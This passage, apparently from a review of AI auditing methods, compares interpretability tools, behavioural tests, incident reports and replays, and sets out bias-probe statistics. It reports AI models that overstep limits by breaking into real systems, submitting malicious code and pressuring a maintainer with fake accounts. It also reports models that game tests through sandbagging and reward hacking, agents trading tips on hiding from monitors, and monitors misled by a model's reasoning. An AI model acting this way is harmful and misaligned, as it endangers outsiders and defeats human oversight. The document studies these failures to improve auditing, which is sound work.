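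This is a good example of two channels working together, but a weak argument for pairing internals with chat in particular. The activation oracle led to success in 14 of the 16 runs, and two of the behavioural tools each did so in 15. An auditor who already had one of those behavioural tools could have gained almost nothing from the autoencoder on this model.

In the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, the investigator found the fault with a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. No interpretability tool helped to find it.

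Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool that expands short instructions into long conversations with the target model, helped the investigator detect one behaviour but made it worse at detecting another. With the transcripts, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a model's concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Across both behaviours, it succeeded 78 times with the transcripts and 77 times without them.

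An auditor could probably keep most of the gain by giving one investigator the transcripts and another only chat, then pooling their guesses. If the two runs succeed independently, at least one would detect deference 74% of the time and the animal welfare behaviour 97% of the time. With two chat-only investigators, the figures would be 46% and nearly 100%. These estimates treat the four models with each behaviour as equally difficult, which they probably aren't. Using two investigators also doubles the work and gives the auditor 20 guesses to check instead of ten.

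### Why good evidence failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator. In one check, a judge that already knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's output pointed to it. Tools that did well on such checks did not always help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Investigators underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it had a tool for writing the start of the model's answer, it often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper model closed much of this gap by doing the work automatically.

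Extra evidence can also distract investigators. Those that read the automated transcripts questioned the target model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which investigators with chat alone almost never raised. With honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. In Seagull's monitoring experiments, a redundant display similarly made people worse at their other task, but an investigator also has to deal with misleading content.

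Finally, evidence is easier to interpret once the answer is known. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers in the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating. Behavioural evidence can be misread in the same way. Summaries of another model's conversations plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

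This matters for the information measures discussed earlier, which assume someone who draws every valid conclusion from a pair of readings. A channel can add a lot of information by these measures and still lower a real investigator's success rate. The size of the loss depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

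Better tools could also narrow it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the output of a tool that explains activations in words. Their changes improved the tool's results on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. However, they found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some of these tasks, even though every measure improves early on.

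### What AuditBench leaves open

AuditBench cannot show which specialised tools to pair, because it only tested them one at a time, each added to chat, with a fixed limit on how much the investigator could write. Combining the sparse autoencoder with the automated transcripts might offset the weaknesses of each, or it might distract the investigator more than either does alone.

The benchmark also measures misses much better than false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so a tool that led to many wrong guesses could still score well. An auditor who has to decide whether a model has any fault would need to see the same tools tested on models without faults.

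The ranking of tools can also change when a tool is rebuilt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a new version of the honesty-steering tool on AuditBench's document-trained models, deriving the steering pattern from different examples and applying it differently. The investigator succeeded about 83–91% of the time with the new version, compared with 35–39% with the original and 42–44% with no steering. The new version performed roughly as well as the best behavioural tool. An auditor who had relied on the original results would have rejected steering as harmful, although the problem was largely with one implementation.

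The way researchers plant a fault can also favour one source of evidence. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The original training rewarded a bare yes or no, and some of the models could no longer explain an answer when asked. Asking for an explanation would work on most real models, so losing that test makes internal tools look more necessary than they are. In AuditBench, a data error taught many of the models with the harder concealment training to invent the user's next message, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them and repeat their experiments.

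Wang and colleagues then trained models to have one of three medical biases and ran an audit much like AuditBench on the 163 models in which the training had worked. The investigator first saw ten of the model's biased answers. It then had 15 turns, and each use of an internal tool took two of them. All three internal tools helped it identify a bias towards low doses for Asian patients. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the investigator's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

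The results also suggest that behavioural evidence is enough when a model's written reasoning includes the cause of its answer, and that internal readings add more when the cause is left out. The more often the patient's race, sex or age appeared in a model's written reasoning, the better the investigator performed without internal tools, with a correlation of 0.79.

### When people weigh the evidence

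Researchers have also run audit games, in which one team builds models and another investigates them without knowing what is in them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. That success rate is much higher than in most AuditBench settings, though the teams had only one model to study and it did have a fault.

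In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) designed an audit that could produce false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. Of the five models in the audit, two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the model builders had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion.

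In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
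| Oak | Underperforms on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. (The percentages are better read as verdicts than as probabilities. The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a sound model, and Taylor and colleagues think this led the team to exaggerate.)

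Behavioural evidence led to most of the auditors' mistakes in the first phase. The builders had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. An automated transcript reader reported strong evidence of sandbagging in Baobab, which was not sandbagging. The auditors also found Yew's behaviour suspicious. Yew was a copy of their trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing, but they expected it to be more capable than the reference model and took its ordinary failures as deliberate.

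The probes correctly indicated a problem with Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tasks, and more consistently so than any other model's. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The auditors had some reason to distrust the probes. One of the odd habits, frequent use of double negatives, set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores also looked high compared with the auditors' small baseline set of ordinary conversations, but not when they were later compared with a larger and more varied set. The auditors checked the probes by telling models to underperform and seeing whether the scores rose. On Oak the scores did not rise, so the auditors correctly discarded the probes for that model. On the other models, the check was not enough to convince them that the probes were detecting deception.

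Training access gave the auditors more persuasive evidence. They trained a model on a single correct worked example of a task and measured how much its results on that task improved. Cedar improved sharply across tasks, and the auditors reversed their verdict. This method can also raise false alarms, since sound models sometimes improve as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

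A new source of evidence can lead auditors from a right answer to a wrong one, as happened with Oak. The auditors had flagged Oak in the first phase, after different prompts improved its results on the hacking puzzles. In the second phase they ran out of time to train it on those puzzles and trained it only on other tasks. Its puzzle results did not improve, so they lowered their suspicion. But Oak was sandbagging only on the puzzles, and training on other tasks did not reveal its hidden ability there. A later check found that one worked example of a puzzle would have raised its score by 35 points.

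The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice round, which is too few to estimate error rates for any channel. But the practice round suggests that the builders' countermeasures made a big difference. In that round, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models using only transcripts and prompts, and raised no false alarms.

The contrast with Anthropic's cascade is partly due to how much each group knew about its probe's reliability. Cunningham and colleagues could use thousands of conversations to set the probe's weight, and equal weights worked well. Taylor's auditors had no comparable record of how often a deception probe is right about sandbagging, so they had to choose a weight by judgement, and for Cedar they chose one close to zero.

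## Incident reports beside tests and probes

An auditor who adds incident reports to tests and probes has to work out what the reports leave out, because nobody has a full list of the faults behind them. Researchers who plant faults in a model, by contrast, know how many there are to find.

### How an incident becomes a report

An incident report exists only if an incident occurs, someone notices it, someone recognises that the AI system caused it, and someone who knows about it discloses it.

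Whether an incident occurs depends on whether the model has the opportunity to cause one. A model that would attack strangers' computers when stuck on an impossible task will have no such attacks on record until someone gives it such a task with internet access.

Even a serious incident can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test in January. The company found out only in August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of test runs that turned out to have internet access.

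Recognising whose AI agents were involved in an incident can depend on luck. For about two months in 2026, AI agents used DSEwiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, and that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Less revealing names would have made the edits harder to trace to any company.

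Developers usually choose whether to disclose an incident. According to a Reuters report cited by CTech, OpenAI officials knew about the wiki weeks before the public did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged not disclosing the incident. These choices also affect collections of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's own documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably reflects how much each company publishes rather than how its agents behave. Collections can also depend on what the press covers. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, classifies the event based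 on a news article.

The number of reports we should expect is therefore a product of five quantities:

$$\text{expected reports}=N\times r\times n\times a\times d$$

$N$ is the number of uses, and $r$ is the share of uses in which an incident occurs. $n$ is the share of incidents that someone notices, $a$ is the share of noticed incidents that someone attributes to the system, and $d$ is the share of attributed incidents that someone discloses.

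Suppose model A has 30 reported incidents in 10 million uses, and model B has 10 in 1 million. A has more reports, but B has more per use. If one in ten of A's incidents becomes a report and six in ten of B's do, then A had about 30 incidents per million uses and B about 17, so A's actual incident rate is higher. Better monitoring can also raise a developer's report count even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

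A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a model has no fault. If a fault has a 10% chance of producing a report in a given year, and models without the fault never produce one, a year without reports lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to 4.5%.

Some incident reports give the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises, according to a technical report quoted by the software developer Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Claude Mythos 5. But these rates come from runs with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, conditions very different from ordinary use.

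The choice of denominator can also greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to cybersecurity, found four incidents of that severity, or one in 120 million. Neither figure is the probability that a Claude model with internet access and no legitimate way to finish its task will attack a third party.

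### Who has to report

The law requires reports of only some of these incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

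California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most of the law's incident categories require actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

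Definitions like these probably leave out much that an auditor would want to know, such as the messages on the wiki, which injured nobody. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so an outside auditor may never see them.

Companies have started to fill the gap voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that don't look like traditional security incidents (statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

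The contents of an incident report matter as much as its existence. METR found that public material on an incident often contains very little information, which makes the incident hard to grade. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators. The most informative investigations of 2026 were possible because the testers had kept complete transcripts.

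### What earlier tests had shown

Many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during tests. All four of Anthropic's were in exercises where a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for its exercises. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's best-known case, which also started in a test. Several OpenAI models broke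 out of an isolated test environment, and the AI company Hugging Face was among those affected.

Each organisation had seen milder versions of the same conduct. Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical, and that another model had searched for users' credentials. *Updates on AISI's work* dates UK AISI's post on cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations to 21 July, a week before AISI detected the incident. OpenAI said in the statement on Engadget that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

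But Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 did not warn of misconduct this severe. Its one faint sign came from comparing two versions of the model, one trained with extra tasks that taught it to respect boundaries and one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it, which it now regards as a mistake.

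AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

### What the incidents added

The incidents therefore partly duplicated the test findings. They were new mainly in their severity and in the circumstances that produced them, which no tester had set up on purpose. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its scope. AISI's exercises had no apparent solution either, because of a configuration error. Careful testers try to avoid broken exercises, so they would tend to miss how a model behaves in one.

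Real environments also respond in ways that a simulation may not. When Mythos 5 published malicious software during one of Anthropic's exercises, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model treated them as part of the simulation. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for the models to commit to a plan and keep following it.

Ordinary users also provide evidence that tests lack. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find a model's misconduct from the way users respond to it. This could reveal faults that no tester had imagined, but it would miss deceptions that users don't notice.

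Incidents can also involve systems that an audit limited to products would not cover. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove that incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

However, early reports can be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view, and that it had inferred too much from what they said they believed.

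### What replays and internal readings added

Replays of the incidents did much to change Anthropic's mind. In a replay, researchers restart a model from a point in a stored transcript, often after editing the transcript, and see what the model does next. In these replays, other software simulates the outside world, so the model's actions can't do damage.

Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by it clearly labelling new evidence as real. The evidence was therefore recognisable as real, and something about the model's situation had changed how it interpreted that evidence.

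The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to its harmful plan, this raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. However, telling the model outright, in a single line, that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

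With Claude Opus 4.7, replays suggested a different cause. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference: the model acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without that evidence. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%. Both models attacked real systems, so the incident reports alone would have made the two cases look alike, but a remedy for one might do little for the other.

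Replays can also show whether an incident's outcome was typical. In Anthropic's third case, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. An auditor with only the original record might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real victim.

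*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments at AISI. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to such a summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, even with all 16. But when the researchers stopped the run and asked, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

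Anthropic also examined the model's internals, with much weaker results. One tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the surroundings were real for 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called them simulated. A second tool found internal signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in such sentences, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Both results are consistent with doubts that the model did not write down, but the first tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive on its own. These readings help to interpret the incident but would probably not have led anyone to discover it.

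The most useful result on combining sources of evidence came from a test of Anthropic's monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after the event. When the monitor could see both the actions and the written reasoning of Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The effect was the opposite for the internal research model, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. Because the reasoning can either hide or reveal a problem, an auditor could run the monitor with and without it and examine whatever either version flags.

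### Why a replay is not a second source

Researchers build a replay of an incident already knowing that the situation triggers the fault, so we should expect the replay to trigger it too. Reproducing the incident is therefore not independent confirmation. Researchers can use the replay to measure how often the fault recurs in that situation and to find what changes the outcome, but not to measure how often the situation arises in normal use.

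A replay may also carry over errors from the original record. In AISI's incident, the model worked from a summary that described real people as personas, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to reword the summary before they could test other explanations. Anthropic notes that a model restarted halfway through an attack may continue partly because the transcript already contains harmful actions.

Both teams also built new scenarios that start without the original transcript. The table shows how often four Claude models misbehaved in them:

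| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 ranked worst in both sets of scenarios, but the misconduct rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about a hundred. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, including faking an identity. By that broader count, Opus 4.8 misbehaved in 27% of AISI's runs instead of 8%. Anthropic's automated tester also tries to draw out misconduct, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. The newer models' rates may be low partly because the models recognised that they were being tested.

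The agreement about Mythos 5 is also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both teams used versions of the automated testing tool Petri, shared transcripts and discussed their results. AISI's 100 varied scenarios show that the conduct was not limited to one maintainer or project, although they all test for the same kind of attack.

An incident that occurs during a test can be counted more than once, because the same run may appear in the tester's results, in an incident report and later in a public database. An auditor could then mistake one event for three separate signs of a fault.

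### Estimating how many faults remain

When two sources of evidence find some of the same faults, the overlap can, in principle, help an auditor estimate how many faults both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose tests find 20 faults and incident reports reveal 15, with 10 on both lists. The tests found 10 of the 15 faults in the reports, so they seem to catch about two-thirds of all faults. If 20 is two-thirds of the total, the total is 30:

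$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each channel found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together the channels found 25 different faults, leaving an estimated 5 unfound. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the overlap had been 8 instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about 10 unfound.

The method assumes that a fault on one list is no more or less likely than any other fault to be on the other list. Channels with shared blind spots break that assumption, as do channels that search different places. The earlier example of channels that each catch half of all faults, with the same or opposite weak spots, shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 faults:

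| Pair of channels | Found by both | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spot | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Uncorrelated | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite weak spots | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

The number of faults still undiscovered can be estimated from how many faults two sources of evidence both find. This estimate is too low when the sources share a weak spot, because they find many of the same faults. If their weak spots are opposite, they find nearly every fault between them but rarely the same one, so the estimate is far too high. If they have no faults in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. An auditor who chooses sources that cover each other's weak spots will therefore find more faults but have a worse basis for estimating how many are left.

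Estimating each kind of fault separately would remove the bias in this example. However, the auditor would have to know the kinds in advance, and the overlap between the channels within each kind would often be too small to use. In the pair with the same weak spot, the channels would have an average of only half a fault of the harder kind in common. Faults that neither channel can find appear in none of the counts, so no version of the two-channel estimate includes them.

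Replays bias the estimate of total faults downward. Suppose again that tests found 20 faults, incident reports found 15, and 10 were on both lists. If the auditor then builds a successful replay for each of the five faults known only from reports, the tests' total rises to 25 and the overlap to 15. The formula now gives a total of 25, which implies that every fault has been found, although nobody has searched anywhere new.

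Anthropic's two searches raise the same problem. The first found three incidents and the wider one found those three plus a fourth, so the formula gives a total of four, with none missed. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the wider search. Both searches also relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could have missed an incident that an AI reader tends to overlook. The size of the second search, which covered 481 million transcripts, is a better reason to think that few serious cases remain.

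## Whether the channels measure the same thing

Bayes' theorem, the formula for joint misses and the capture-recapture estimate all assume that two channels provide evidence about the same fault. Research on interfaces and engineering makes a similar assumption. CARE defines redundancy relative to one goal, and sensor fusion treats two cameras as views of one scene. The assumption is usually safe for a camera and a radar, because a target has one position. It is less safe for audits, but premise 2, that audit channels measure one fixed state of affairs, depends on it.

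If a behavioural test and an interpretability probe disagree, at least one of them is wrong if they measure the same thing, but both may be right if they measure different things.

### One claim, three targets

A behavioural test of whether a model is biased against a group samples what the model does under conditions the tester chose. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, using applications that differed only in signals of race and gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed very little bias. The researchers then kept the warnings and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates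 appeared, consistently favouring Black and female candidates, though both results were accurate for the conditions tested.

A probe detects what a model represents, and a model can represent a group without treating it badly. Any model that correctly parses "She is a doctor" represents the doctor as a woman, so a probe can find gender in a model that treats everyone alike.

The probe's score also depends on the texts. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe one probe on one model that scores 1.0 when every sentence mentions gender and 0.70 when about seven in ten sentences don't. The score is the chance that the probe correctly orders a random pair of sentences, one from each group. If 70% of sentences are neutral, 49% of pairs contain no clue, and the probe can only guess, getting about half of them right. Even a perfect probe could therefore score no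 higher than about 0.76 (0.51 + 0.245). With a hundred sentences and fewer clues, the score in their example falls to 0.55, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li argue that the auditor should then report that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

An incident report concerns a model deployed with particular tools and instructions. If applicants show that an employer's screening tool favours one group, their evidence applies to the model combined with that employer's prompt and software, a combination the developer may never have tested.

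Karvonen and Marks's experiments show how all three channels could give different results without any of them being wrong. In four models whose internals they could edit, the simple test showed minimal bias and the realistic one showed gaps of up to 11%. Neutralising the internal directions that tracked race and gender reduced the gaps, typically to under 1%. An auditor of such a model could correctly find no gap in a simple test, detect a representation of race with a probe, and learn from a complaint that an employer's tool favours one group.

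### Associations and decisions

The evidence is mixed on whether an internal association is an early sign of unequal treatment. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that a 2021 comparison of many trained models found no correlation between the two that held reliably across tasks and languages. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites later studies on both sides, some of which found stronger links in prompted models and in tasks such as summarisation.

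*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions in the same eight models, using prompts for both. The models first divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Surnames linked to the elite received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then scored matched profiles for university admission, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, replacing a common surname with an elite one changed the scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the study had defined in advance as negligible. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

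Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association of the eight models, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. An auditor who used the association scores to measure unfair decisions would have been badly misled about Gemini. Across all eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20, though eight models are too few to rule out a much stronger link. Surnames might also matter more when a model has less relevant evidence than these profiles contained.

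### When an internal test finds more bias

The bias audits by Cyberey and colleagues are a harder case, because the internal method appeared to find unequal treatment that the behavioural test had missed. Their method measures how much a model's decisions depend on a concept such as gender:

1. Run the model on texts that convey gender to different degrees, and find the direction in its activations that tracks the difference. This is the steering vector, $v$.
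2. Take gender words out of the test case, cancel whatever trace of gender remains along that direction, and add a chosen amount $\lambda$.
3. Repeat with $\lambda$ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope is the sensitivity score.

In symbols, step 2 replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one and $\rho$ is the amount of gender signal already present. If the model ignores gender, the line is flat.

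Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with the ordinary behavioural test on four kinds of decision. Both methods found little bias in most models on university admissions and medical questions, so steering doesn't always produce bias. The methods diverged on credit scoring, where the models estimated how likely each of 1,000 loan applicants was to be a bad risk. For Llama 3.1, the behavioural test, which stated the applicant's gender outright, found a gap of under one point, while steering gave a score of about five.

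To find out whether the larger figure was real, the researchers ran a different behavioural test. They removed the stated gender and gave each applicant a first name from US birth records, which show how many girls and boys received each name. Negative scores in the table mean that the model rated men as worse risks than women:

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Names at least 90% one sex | Names almost exclusive to one sex |
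|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −1.26 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −1.02 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −0.44 | −1.84 |

With the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap grew to more than four points. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the result with these names was in the opposite direction to the original result and matched the direction found by steering. This is good evidence that the steering scores reflected something that ordinary inputs can also trigger.

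It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias. Llama's gap was only 1.26 points for the wider set of names, and Qwen's didn't grow with more gendered names. The columns also use different scales. The paper's formula defines the steering score as the change per unit of $\lambda$, but the range from masculine to feminine covers two units, so 4.26 and 5.11 look similar partly because of the units used.

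Names may convey age, class or ethnicity as well as gender. Cyberey and colleagues checked how much each perturbation disturbed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, on the decision. Steering changed any one fact's share of the variation in decisions by at most 0.01, compared with at most 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. Adding names, the test they used to confirm the steering result, therefore isolated gender least well of the three.

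The first test correctly measured how writing "male" or "female" on an application affects the rating. Its result is nearly right for Llama if the claim under audit is that the model ignores that entry. But the test missed something if the claim is that an applicant's gender makes no difference to the rating, because real applicants have names, which also convey gender. An auditor would be wrong to treat the label as a stand-in for everything that conveys gender.

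Steering, by contrast, may cover too much. The researchers built the gender vector from sentences full of stereotyped traits so that it would capture indirect associations as well as words like "she". A model that responds to the vector may therefore be responding to a stereotype of women rather than to the fact that an applicant is a woman.

The courtroom result for Saul-7B, the legal model, has less support because the name test covered only credit scoring. The sensitivity score of about 20 came from a steering vector derived from dialect. A second vector, derived from texts by people writing under real or assumed racial identities, gave 4.6. Both scores indicated more convictions for Black defendants, but the first was about four times the second. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that the vectors came from different layers of the model, with different scaling. Dialect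 also conveys more than race, so the vectors may represent somewhat different concepts.

### Errors that a probe registers and stated confidence does not

Sometimes one channel is poor and the other measures something different. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small language models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 in all five models and settings, but the models' own words gave almost no sign of the error. When asked for confidence scores, the models gave scores that clustered at two extreme values, and their high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their low-confidence ones.

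The probe detected that something in a problem was wrong, but not whether the error would spoil the final answer. Models sometimes recovered from the error, and among the corrupted problems, the probe's scores for predicting the outcome were between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. In another experiment, the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step. The probe then raised far fewer alarms, but the final answers were no more accurate.

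An auditor could rely on this probe to check whether a model registers bad inputs, but could not rely on either channel to check whether the model's answers are trustworthy. The disagreement between the channels would not help the auditor choose between them.

### A table for separating traits from methods

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. A questionnaire on honesty, for example, may partly record a willingness to give flattering answers. Measuring one trait by one method can't separate the two influences, so they measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations.

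Here is an invented table for an auditor who measures gender bias and race bias in many models, using a behavioural test and an internal measurement. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated readings of the same kind:

| | Test: gender | Test: race | Internal: gender | Internal: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test: gender** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Test: race** | 0.34 | (0.90) | | |
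| **Internal: gender** | 0.53 | 0.11 | (0.90) | |
| **Internal: race** | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.58 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

- Different methods should agree on the same trait. The two figures of 0.53 show moderate agreement.
- That agreement should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. It does, since 0.53 is well above 0.11.
- It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The behavioural test passes, at 0.34, but the internal measurement fails, at 0.58. Its gender and race scores resemble each other more than either resembles the matching test.
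- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three traits.

Auditors are most likely to overlook the third condition. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1937 study of rats, in which an obstruction box and an activity wheel each measured hunger and thirst. The two devices' results correlated at only 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself. The wheel was probably measuring how much each rat liked to run, but someone with only the wheel data might have concluded that hungrier rats are also thirstier.

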